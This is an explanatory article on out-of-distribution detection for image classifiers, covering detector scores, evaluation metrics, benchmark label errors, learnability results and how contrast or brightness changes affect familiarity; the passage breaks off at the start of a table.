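# Out-of-distribution detection: telling unfamiliar inputs from a poor model

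## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how does a detector work?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same kind of data as the model's training examples. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. A classifier returns a label even when every label on the list is wrong, and it often assigns that label a high probability. A detector runs beside the classifier and computes a score for each input. If the score falls below a threshold, the system withholds the prediction or hands the case to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier that should reject selfies and a self-driving car that should hand control back to the driver in a scene unlike any in its training data.

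### Three photographs and three warnings

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, then gives it three new pictures. The first shows a dog in thick fog, so the image has very low contrast. The second shows an aeroplane. The third is a clear photograph of a dog, much like thousands in the training set, but the classifier labels it a cat.

An operator would want a warning about all three pictures, for different reasons. The foggy dog has a correct label, and the classifier may well assign it, but the developer measured the classifier's accuracy on clear pictures, and that figure may not hold in fog. The aeroplane has no correct label. Even a much better cat-and-dog classifier would have to output "cat" or "dog", so the only good outcome is a rejection. The clear photograph of a dog is an ordinary picture that the classifier handles poorly, so the useful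 response is to distrust the classifier or retrain it. If the same alarm went off for all three, the operator would not know whether to check the camera, the list of labels or the model.

Some vocabulary helps to keep the cases apart. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which, by assumption, the training examples came. An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from that distribution, and out-of-distribution if it comes from another. Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. Under *covariate shift* the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the label that goes with a given input, stays as it was. Fog does this. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate it with a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when the training dogs all sat on grass. Under *semantic shift*, inputs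 arrive from classes for which the model has no label. The aeroplane is one case; a fox, which Tamang and colleagues use as their example, is a nastier one because it looks rather like a dog. (The formal definitions vary. Tamang and colleagues write semantic shift as a change in $p(y \mid x)$, Yang and colleagues as a change in $p(y)$. Both cover the arrival of a new class.)

The mislabelled dog involves no shift. It is a target for *failure detection*, which aims to flag the inputs that a given model gets wrong, whatever the cause.

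According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection targets only semantic shift, on the reasoning that a good classifier should still label a dog in fog as a dog. They make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where an operator may want predictions only for inputs that closely match the training data.

### From a picture to a score

An image classifier works in stages. Its layers turn the pixels into *features*, which here means the vector of activations in the next-to-last layer. The last layer takes weighted sums of the features and produces one raw score per class; these raw scores are the *logits*. The *softmax* function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

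$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

If we add a third label, rabbit, to the classifier, a picture might produce logits of 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for rabbit. The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 58.32, gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest of these, 0.936, is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP). It can serve directly as an OOD score, with high values meaning familiar and low values unfamiliar. A picture with logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 would have an MSP of 0.40, not far above the one-third that three equal logits would give. A strange picture is expected to resemble no class in particular and so produce nearly equal probabilities, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

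Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 7 and 6 produce the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, so MSP discards any information in their overall size. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the *energy score*, which keeps that information. It is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the energy with its sign flipped so that higher means more familiar. The score is 10.07 for the larger logits and 4.07 for the smaller. For two real images in that paper, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number, the softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. *TriScore* (2026) builds on the energy score but first subtracts each logit's average value on ID data, because some classes receive high logits whatever the picture.

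Feature-based scores stop one stage earlier and measure distance. The best-known comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The recipe runs the training set through the network and records the feature vector $f(x)$ of every picture. Averaging the vectors within each class $c$ gives a class mean $\mu_c$. Pooling all the deviations from the class means gives a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features spread in each direction and which of them vary together. The score of a new picture is then

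$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

or, in words, minus the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class mean.

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales distance in each direction relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 within a class. A picture that lies 2 units from the dog mean along the first feature has a squared distance of $2^2/4 = 1$. A picture 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of $2^2/0.25 = 16$, since dogs rarely differ that much in that feature. By contrast, the straight-line distance is 2 for both pictures. The method assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud in feature space, and that all the clouds have the same shape. If so, $M(x)$ is, up to a factor and a constant, the logarithm of the density (probability per unit of volume) at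 $f(x)$ under the nearest cloud.

Lee and colleagues tried this on a network they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the unfamiliar inputs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, MSP accepted 67.5% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score accepted 45.5%. Adjusting each input slightly before scoring and taking a weighted combination of scores from several layers cut the Mahalanobis score's figure to 3.6%.

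All of these scores are *post-hoc*, meaning they don't change the trained network. There are many others, including some that combine logits with features and some that use earlier layers or gradients. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks that shared one architecture and one training set but differed in training method. No detector performed best in every case.

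### From a score to a decision

A score becomes a detector once it has a threshold, which operators usually choose using only ID data. For example, an operator might set aside 1,000 cat and dog photographs that were not used in training, compute their scores and put the threshold just above the 50th lowest, so that 95% of them pass. A threshold based on training photographs would be too strict, because a network is usually more confident about pictures it has already fitted.

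This procedure sets the rate of false alarms on familiar pictures at about 5%. How many unfamiliar pictures get through depends on which ones the detector is given, so researchers need a sample of OOD inputs to measure it. Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and the operator then tries the detector on ten new pictures.

| Pictures | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five cats and dogs (ID) | 0.99, 0.96, 0.91, 0.84, 0.66 |
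| Five other things (OOD) | 0.93, 0.72, 0.58, 0.55, 0.51 |

Two of the five OOD pictures score above the threshold, at 0.93 and 0.72. The *false positive rate at 95%*, or FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. "Positive" here means "accepted as ID". A lower rate is better, and in this example it is 2/5, or 40%.

The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a more familiar score than a randomly chosen OOD input. The table holds 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The ID pictures at 0.99 and 0.96 each score higher than all five OOD pictures, those at 0.91 and 0.84 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.66 scores higher than three. The ID picture therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives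 an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability described above.

A score can be better by FPR@95 but worse by AUROC. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network and tested it against images of house numbers, FPR@95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC worsened slightly, from 0.919 to 0.910. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose, so FPR@95 is more relevant to someone who has already decided to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

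The probability that a particular alarm is right depends on the share of inputs that are OOD, as well as on these two rates. The detector in the table catches 60% of OOD inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of ID inputs. If one input in a hundred is OOD, then among 10,000 inputs it raises 60 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in nine is correct. In practice nobody knows the share of OOD inputs in advance, and Krumpl and colleagues treat it as unknown in their problem statement.

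### Where the field came from

Statisticians have studied outliers and anomalies for many decades. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the deep-learning version is young and traces it to a call in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an agenda of open research problems. The 2016 paper considers a model that developers train on one distribution and deploy on another. It says the model should often perform well on the new distribution and should give a signal when it performs badly. The concern was that models would fail without anyone noticing. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones, often with high confidence, and a medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for a doctor. The paper called for a warning about bad performance, which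 an unfamiliar input may or may not cause.

Later that year Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as a simple first attempt. They tested whether it could tell a classifier's correct predictions from its errors and, separately, ID inputs from OOD ones. On CIFAR-10 it did about equally well at both, with an AUROC of 0.93 for detecting errors and 0.95 for detecting photographs of scenes from another dataset. They warned against taking the probabilities at face value, since a network for classifying handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. MSP was still useful because the probabilities on errors and OOD inputs tended to be lower than on correct predictions, even when all of them were high. It worked less well when the unfamiliar data was similar to the familiar data.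 With a part-of-speech tagger for newswire text, MSP separated newswire from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC was only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

Researchers then began to study the two problems separately. By 2022, when Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues reviewed the field in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, there were separate communities for misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification (in which a model abstains when its confidence is low) and uncertainty quantification. Researchers in all four stated much the same goal, to catch a classifier's mistakes in the real world, but evaluated their methods differently. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, still describe most work as treating OOD detection and error prediction separately.

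*Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys only OOD detection and lists misclassification detection as a neighbouring topic. The 2025 survey by Tamang and colleagues is a good current starting point for covariate and semantic shift together, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) has a section on detection with large language and vision models.

### What a benchmark counts as out-of-distribution

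Computing FPR@95 or AUROC requires knowing which inputs are OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel dealt with this by using existing datasets, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with both this step and the name of the field. The convention has hardly changed since. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, count that dataset's test split as ID, and count the test split of another dataset as OOD. A typical pair is CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Yang and colleagues add the condition that the two datasets must have no classes in common.

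Larger benchmarks sort OOD sets by difficulty. Krumpl and colleagues use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, as the ID data. Their "near" OOD sets contain new classes that resemble ImageNet's, their "far" sets include close-ups of textures, and their "extreme" sets contain handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothing. The researchers also use synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

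The convention is easy to apply and reproduce because nobody has to inspect the images. Each image is labelled ID or OOD according to the dataset it comes from, so an unrecognisable blur in the CIFAR-10 test split counts as ID, and a detector that flags it is scored as wrong. Of the three photographs from the cat-and-dog classifier, the aeroplane fits the scheme well. The mislabelled dog counts as ID, so a detector is scored as right for accepting it, which Jaeger and colleagues object to. The foggy dog would usually appear in neither set, since the OOD set consists almost entirely of new classes.

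## Is there a correct answer to whether a single input is out of distribution?

Benchmarks label an image as in or out of distribution by which dataset it came from. A deployed system isn't told the source and usually can't infer it from the image alone, because two sources can produce the same image. A photograph of a dog might come from the pool that supplied the training set or from another pool that also contains dogs. A definite answer therefore requires someone to specify more than the training data.

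### Many regions hold 95% of the data

Many different regions hold most of the ID data, so a detector that flags everything outside one of them can give different answers depending on which region is chosen. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, illustrate this with N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability. So does everything below 1.64, and so does everything above −1.64. The whole line except the interval from −0.063 to 0.063 also holds 95%, and a detector using that region would flag 0, the peak of the curve.

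All four detectors raise false alarms on 5% of ID inputs, so ID data gives no reason to prefer one of them. They differ in which unfamiliar inputs they catch. Most people would choose the first region because it is the shortest and contains the points of highest density. That is a sensible default if OOD inputs tend to turn up where ID inputs are sparse, but this is an assumption about the OOD inputs. (Which region is the shortest also depends on the coordinates that describe the input.)

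In many dimensions, two sensible rules can give different answers for the same input. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all of its probability lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units away. A rule that accepts the points of highest density accepts the centre, while a *typicality* rule, which accepts points whose log-density is close to the average, rejects it. This can happen even when both rules are set to accept 95% of the data.

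### What Bayes' rule asks for

Let $\pi$ be the share of incoming inputs that are OOD. Write $p(x \mid \text{ID})$ and $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ for the densities of the two sources at an input $x$. Bayes' rule gives the probability that $x$ is OOD:

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi \, p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{\pi \, p(x \mid \text{OOD}) + (1-\pi)\, p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

The probability that $x$ is ID has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other cancels it and leaves the odds:

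$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})}$$

Of these quantities, training data helps to estimate only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. The share $\pi$ depends on where the system runs, and $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ is even harder to estimate because "everything else" isn't a single distribution that anyone could sample from.

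An example from Li and colleagues shows how much the missing terms matter. In it, ID inputs follow N(0,1) and OOD inputs follow N(2,1), a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. The ratio of OOD density to ID density is then $e^{2x-2}$.

| Input | ID density | OOD density | Ratio favours | P(OOD) if 1% of inputs are OOD | P(OOD) if 50% are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −3 | 0.0044 | 0.0000015 | ID, by about 3,000 to 1 | 0.0003% | 0.03% |
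| x = 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | neither | 1% | 50% |
| x = 3 | 0.0044 | 0.242 | OOD, by about 55 to 1 | 36% | 98% |

The input at −3 is rare among ID data, with a density about 90 times lower than at the peak, and a detector that accepts −1.96 to 1.96 would flag it. But an OOD source centred on 2 would produce it far more rarely, so it almost certainly came from the ID source. The input at 3 has the same ID density as the one at −3, but it should probably be flagged unless OOD inputs are rare. At 1 the two densities are equal, so the input gives no evidence either way and the answer remains the prior $\pi$.

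If the OOD source were N(−2,1) instead, the verdicts on −3 and 3 would swap, though the ID data would be the same. Even a perfect model of the ID data therefore needn't be the best detector. When the OOD source is N(2,1), scoring inputs by their true ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while treating larger numbers as less familiar gives 0.92. Li and colleagues ask which bell curve of width 1 would give the best density score, and find that its centre lies infinitely far to the left, where it describes the ID data very poorly.

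Several inputs from one source are much more informative than one, because their ratios multiply. Ten independent inputs that average 2 favour the OOD source by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to one. This calculation assumes that all ten came from the same source and that the OOD source's distribution is known.

### Could geometry settle it?

A definition that needed no second distribution would avoid these difficulties. One could call an input unfamiliar if it lies outside the *convex hull* of the training set, where a model has to extrapolate rather than interpolate. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

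*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that practically every new image lies outside the convex hull of the training images. The argument starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies in the convex hull of $N$ earlier points goes to 0 if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 1 if $N$ is above it. This threshold is already about 11 trillion points for $d = 100$, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

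Real images don't fill a ball uniformly, so they also measured how often test images fall inside the hull of the training images. They took larger and larger patches from the centre of each image, and the share of test patches inside the training hull fell exponentially, nearing zero long before the patches covered the whole image. Using a trained network's features instead of pixels didn't help much. For ImageNet, 90% of test images fell inside the hull with 10 randomly chosen features, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. The problem remains even if the images lie on a simple curved surface within pixel space. In a synthetic test with points along a one-dimensional curve, the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the curve.

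This is a good argument against using the hull to define what is familiar. Test images come from the training distribution by construction, and networks classify them accurately, so lying outside the hull indicates neither a new source nor a likely error. The argument does not show that all test images are unfamiliar, or that a network that classifies them accurately will handle other inputs outside the hull. A point can be only slightly outside. If several points lie on a circle, for example, each is outside the hull of the others, however close its neighbours are. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same observation about distributions whose probability concentrates near their boundary, as it does in high dimensions.

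The convex hull of the training set can also contain unfamiliar inputs. The pixel-by-pixel average of a dog photograph and a cat photograph from that set lies inside the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure, unlike anything in the set.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test samples lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. This is hard to reconcile with the feature results above, and the answer may depend on the network and the method of measurement. The two papers agree on the more useful point that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot found that measures of closeness to the training set were more closely related to accuracy.

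### Is a cat out-of-distribution for a dog-versus-vehicle classifier?

Most benchmarks define OOD by class rather than by geometry. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to separate dogs from vehicles, and a user gives it a picture of a cat. The cat belongs to neither class, so it is OOD by the usual convention. If the developer had used the same photographs but named the first class "animal", the cat would have a correct label, and a good classifier should assign it. The training images, the network's weights and the picture of the cat are identical in both cases. Only the developer's intended meaning for the label differs, and no score computed from the pixels or the weights can recover that.

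Li and colleagues describe OOD as ultimately user-defined. In their example, a model learns how common each breed is from a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a score based on rarity makes every dog look much stranger than every cat. An operator who wants to catch other animals should treat both cats and dogs as familiar, and would do better to model only those two categories. An operator who wants to catch unusual breeds would need to model the breeds.

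Biology doesn't always settle whether an input is OOD either. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests detectors on a benchmark in which dogs are ID and wolves are OOD, though many taxonomists treat the dog as a subspecies of the wolf. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many such cases. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) discuss its orangutan class, which is defined as both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*. The Latin name refers only to the Bornean species, so a photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits one part of the definition but not the other. They decided that such an image can't serve as an OOD example. They did accept the northern elephant seal as OOD, partly because, unlike ImageNet's sea lions, it has no external ears. That decision is defensible, but few operators would have thought of the criterion beforehand.

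### What audits of the benchmarks found

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet were free of ImageNet classes. They counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They examined 400 random images from each set and left out the unclear ones.

| OOD test set | What it contains | Images that show an ImageNet class |
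|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | living things photographed by naturalists | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | classes close to ImageNet's | 41.6% |
| Textures | surfaces and patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | images chosen to fool a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs checked by people | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | selected plant species | 2.5% |

Some of this comes from overlapping classes. Places has a class for hayfields and ImageNet has one for hay. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which would fit ImageNet's mushroom class. Other cases come from objects that happen to be in the picture. One picture of a flying fox, a kind of bat that isn't an ImageNet class, has oranges in the background, which are an ImageNet class.

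The errors affect which detectors appear to be good. A strong network recognised the oranges in the flying-fox picture confidently enough for the detector to accept the image, which the benchmark scored as a mistake. A weaker network labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector rejected it, which the benchmark scored as correct. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed mistakes were images with ImageNet objects. Removing such images cut FPR@95 by more than half in some cases. The researchers then built a cleaner test set, NINCO, by inspecting every image themselves. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

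ID test sets have the opposite fault of containing OOD images. An earlier project had re-examined all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and left 2,597 without a class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) gave these to two experienced annotators, who used reverse image search, a description written by a language model and examples of similar classes. A third annotator joined them to discuss any disagreement. They judged 655 images to be OOD, including one of a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Another 962 did show an ImageNet class. The annotators could not commit to a label for the remaining 980, or 38%.

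Even when annotators were confident that an image belonged to no ImageNet class, they were often wrong. The earlier annotators had marked 474 of the images this way, and the new team found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of them. These are the hardest images in the set, so we can infer little from these figures about ordinary photographs, for which the class rule usually gives a clear answer. But near the boundary, the "correct answer" used to score a detector may itself be wrong or missing. The 655 confirmed OOD images were also very hard for machines, and no combination of classifier and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried got FPR@95 below 51%.

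### What learning theory proves

Even with better labels, a detector would still learn only from ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether any algorithm could guarantee good detection given enough ID data. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from an ID distribution and nothing from the OOD distribution. It must pick a rule from a fixed family, where each rule assigns every input either a known class or the label "OOD". A *domain* is a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD. Detection is *learnable* over a collection of domains if, as $n$ grows, the learner's expected loss approaches that of the best rule in the family for every domain in the collection, at a rate fixed in advance.

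Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm succeeds when the collection contains every possible domain, except with trivial families of rules. The obstacle is overlap between the two distributions, as the Gaussian example shows. At $x = 1$ the best decision is to accept if fewer than half of the inputs are OOD and reject if more than half are. The training data are draws from N(0,1) in both cases, so the learner can't choose the right rule for each.

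*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, proves impossibility for AUROC too, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs. The Gaussian example again makes this plausible, because an OOD source centred on 2 requires ranking larger numbers as stranger, while one centred on −2 requires the reverse ranking.

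Even if the two distributions never overlap, a finite training set has gaps between its points, and a gap might contain OOD inputs or ID inputs that the learner hasn't seen yet. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still unlearnable in this case for many families of rules with finite *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a family is. In ordinary supervised learning, finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the result by dropping the restriction on the rules. Their proof involves rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. The learner can't tell which number is the exception, however many ID numbers it sees.

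Garov and Chaudhuri also relaxed the definition of success from *uniform* to *non-uniform* learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every domain in the collection. Non-uniform learnability lets the required number of examples vary by domain, with no upper limit. In the table, a distribution's "region" is the set of inputs it can produce.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
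|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD regions don't overlap | no | no |
| The regions are more than a known distance apart | yes | yes, if the ID region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and either the ID or the OOD density varies smoothly, to a known degree | yes | yes, if the ID region also has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | no, in two or more dimensions | no, in two or more dimensions |
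| No overlap, the ID region is convex, and the ID distribution has a density | yes | no, in two or more dimensions |

For the second row, the learner accepts every input within a distance $\tau$ of a training point and rejects the rest. If the regions are more than $\tau$ apart, it never accepts an OOD input, and it accepts more and more of the ID data as training points accumulate. In the last row, the learner accepts the convex hull of the training set. That works eventually, but judging by the counts from Balestriero and colleagues, it could take a very large training set. Natural images also don't form a convex region in pixel space, as the double exposure of a dog and a cat illustrates.

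Every row with a "yes" includes a claim about where OOD inputs do *not* occur, and ID data can't confirm it. An operator has to justify the claim from knowledge of the application. It may be quite reasonable for a camera on a factory line, where few unfamiliar objects can appear and they look nothing like the product, but much less so for a car on a public road.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers the worst domain in a collection, but a detector can still do well on the domains where it is used. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and benchmarks may have some of the helpful properties in the table. Fang and colleagues take a similar view of images that differ clearly from the ID data in both label and style, where their theory allows learning. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

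### When nobody can list the training data

All of this assumes that somebody knows what the ID data is, which is doubtful for models trained on billions of images or documents from the web. Nobody can go through the whole collection to check whether it contains elephant seals, though it probably does.

Calling a dataset OOD can then be false. Li and colleagues compared 54 image classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of classes absent from the usual 1,000. Its pictures come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection on which developers had pretrained some of the best models before tuning them on the 1,000 classes. For those models, MSP's AUROC jumped, while accuracy on ImageNet itself barely changed. They had already been trained on examples of the supposedly unseen classes, so part of the improvement reflects the pretraining data and is little evidence of how the models would handle unfamiliar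 inputs.

With models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, researchers usually define ID by the task rather than the training data. They list class names and count an image as ID if it shows something on the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues did this with eight such models, using the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The model turns the image and each name into vectors, and the similarity between the image's vector and a name's vector replaces the logit for that class. MSP and the energy score then work much as before.

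Some detectors also supply names that are *not* on the list. Let $A$ be the image's total similarity to the listed names, after exponentiation, and $B$ its total similarity to the extra ones. A method called NegLabel uses the score

$$s(x) = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

and flags the image if the score is low. Suppose a picture of a barb has $A = 3$ and $B = 1$, for a score of 0.75. If someone adds the word "barb" to the extra names and it contributes 6 to $B$, the score drops to 0.3. The image and the model haven't changed. NegLabel takes its extra names from a dictionary and keeps those least similar to the listed classes, while a later method, EOE, asks a language model to propose plausible outliers. Either way, someone has supplied a rough guess at the term that Bayes' rule needs and that ID data can't provide, namely what the OOD inputs will look like.

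## When does a change of contrast, brightness or zoom make an image unfamiliar?

Extra class names can help a detector reject a picture of a barb, but they don't help with the dog in fog, because its class is already on the list and only the look of the picture has changed. Such changes range from a passing cloud to a whiteout, so we also need to ask how large a change must be to matter.

### Contrast as a formula

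Suppose a file stores each pixel as a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let $m$ be the average over the whole picture. A contrast change with factor $c$ moves every pixel towards or away from that average:

$$x'_i = m + c\,(x_i - m)$$

A contrast factor of $c = 1$ leaves the picture unchanged. At $c = 0.5$, each pixel's difference from the average $m$ halves, so in a picture with an average of 0.5, pixels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. At $c = 0$, every pixel equals $m$ and the picture is plain grey. A simple brightness change multiplies each pixel by a factor $b$ and sets any result above 1 to 1. A zoom by a factor $z$ keeps the central $1/z$ of the width and height and enlarges it to full size.

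Each factor can vary continuously, and no value marks a sudden change in the kind of picture it produces. The three changes destroy different information. A contrast change with $c > 0$ is reversible in theory if $m$ and $c$ are known. In practice it loses detail, because image files usually store only 256 levels of brightness. A grey picture that used them all has about 26 left at $c = 0.1$ and three or four at $c = 0.01$. Brightening loses information sooner. With $b = 2$, every pixel above 0.5 turns pure white, and no later correction can tell those pixels apart. Zooming discards whatever lay near the edges.

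At contrast $c = 0$, photos of a dog and an aeroplane with the same average brightness become the same grey rectangle, so the image no longer determines the label. Covariate shift is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. This is true of light fog, but at $c = 0$ the label is correct only in the sense that it describes the original photo.

You also can't tell the contrast setting from a picture alone. A common measure of contrast is the standard deviation of the pixel values, and changing the contrast by a factor $c$ multiplies this standard deviation by $c$. At $c = 0.4$, a crisp photograph's standard deviation drops from 0.25 to 0.10, but the training set may already contain hazy photographs at 0.10. An operator could flag every picture with less contrast than 99% of the training set. This rule is usable, but the 99% is a choice, as was the 95% for the regions of a bell curve.

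### Where a threshold could go

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured one trained classifier's accuracy at each step. The last two columns below are calculated from those accuracies.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Error rate | Handing over every image pays if an error costs more than |
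|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.937 | 0.063 | 15.9 handovers |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.196 | 5.1 handovers |
| 3 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 2.2 handovers |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 1.6 handovers |

When images are brightened by a factor of 2, accuracy falls by 13 points, but four predictions in five are still right. Guérin and colleagues see no clear way to set the threshold at which such images become out of distribution. Looking at single images doesn't help either, since the classifier still labels one cat correctly at factor 4 and gets one frog wrong with no brightening. They also show a dog at factor 4 and ask whether the image should still count as a picture of a dog.

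Their least ambiguous definition applies to sets of images. A set is OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user sets. The images at factor 2 are OOD if the user requires an accuracy of 0.9, but only those at factor 4 are OOD if the user requires 0.5. Because the definition describes a set and a particular classifier, it can't determine whether a single photograph is OOD. Someone also has to label the set to measure the accuracy.

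The user can set the threshold by comparing the harm of an error with the burden of handing an image to a person, rather than by taste. Suppose that every handover is equally burdensome and that the person always gets the image right. If an error is N times as bad as a handover, handing over all the images at a given factor is worthwhile when the error rate at that factor exceeds 1/N. A system for which N is 10 should accept original images and hand over those at factor 2. A photo album for which an error is no worse than a handover should accept everything in the table. The threshold depends on the application and the classifier's accuracy, not on how strange the images are.

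Benchmark designers have to pick a setting without such details. In their experiments, Guérin and colleagues counted images at factor 3 as OOD.

### The same image can be familiar to one model and not to another

Developers routinely alter training images at random, a practice called *augmentation*. One common method, colour jitter, randomly changes the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of each image every time it is used in training. With a strength of 0.8, the contrast factor $c$ can fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8. Suppose a photograph of a dog is shown at $c = 0.3$. Training with this jitter includes many dogs at about that contrast, while training on the same photographs without it may include almost none. If the training distribution means whatever the network received during training, the photograph is familiar to a network trained with the jitter and may be unfamiliar to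 one trained without it.

Preprocessing can have an even stronger effect. Some systems subtract each picture's own average and divide by its own standard deviation before the network receives it. That cancels $m$ and $c$ exactly, apart from rounding:

$$\frac{x'_i - m}{c\,s} = \frac{c\,(x_i - m)}{c\,s} = \frac{x_i - m}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the original. For such a system a moderate change of contrast doesn't exist. A system that uses one average and one standard deviation for the whole dataset gets no such protection.

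Augmentation makes a network more accurate on the kinds of change it includes, but may not help with other changes that look similar. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* with ImageNet-ES, a set of about 202,000 photographs. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a darkened room and photographed each one many times, with the ceiling lamps on or off and with different camera sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture settings. They then trained one network further with different augmentations and measured its accuracy in percent.

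| Augmentation used in training | Ordinary pictures | Digitally corrupted pictures | Real camera and lighting changes |
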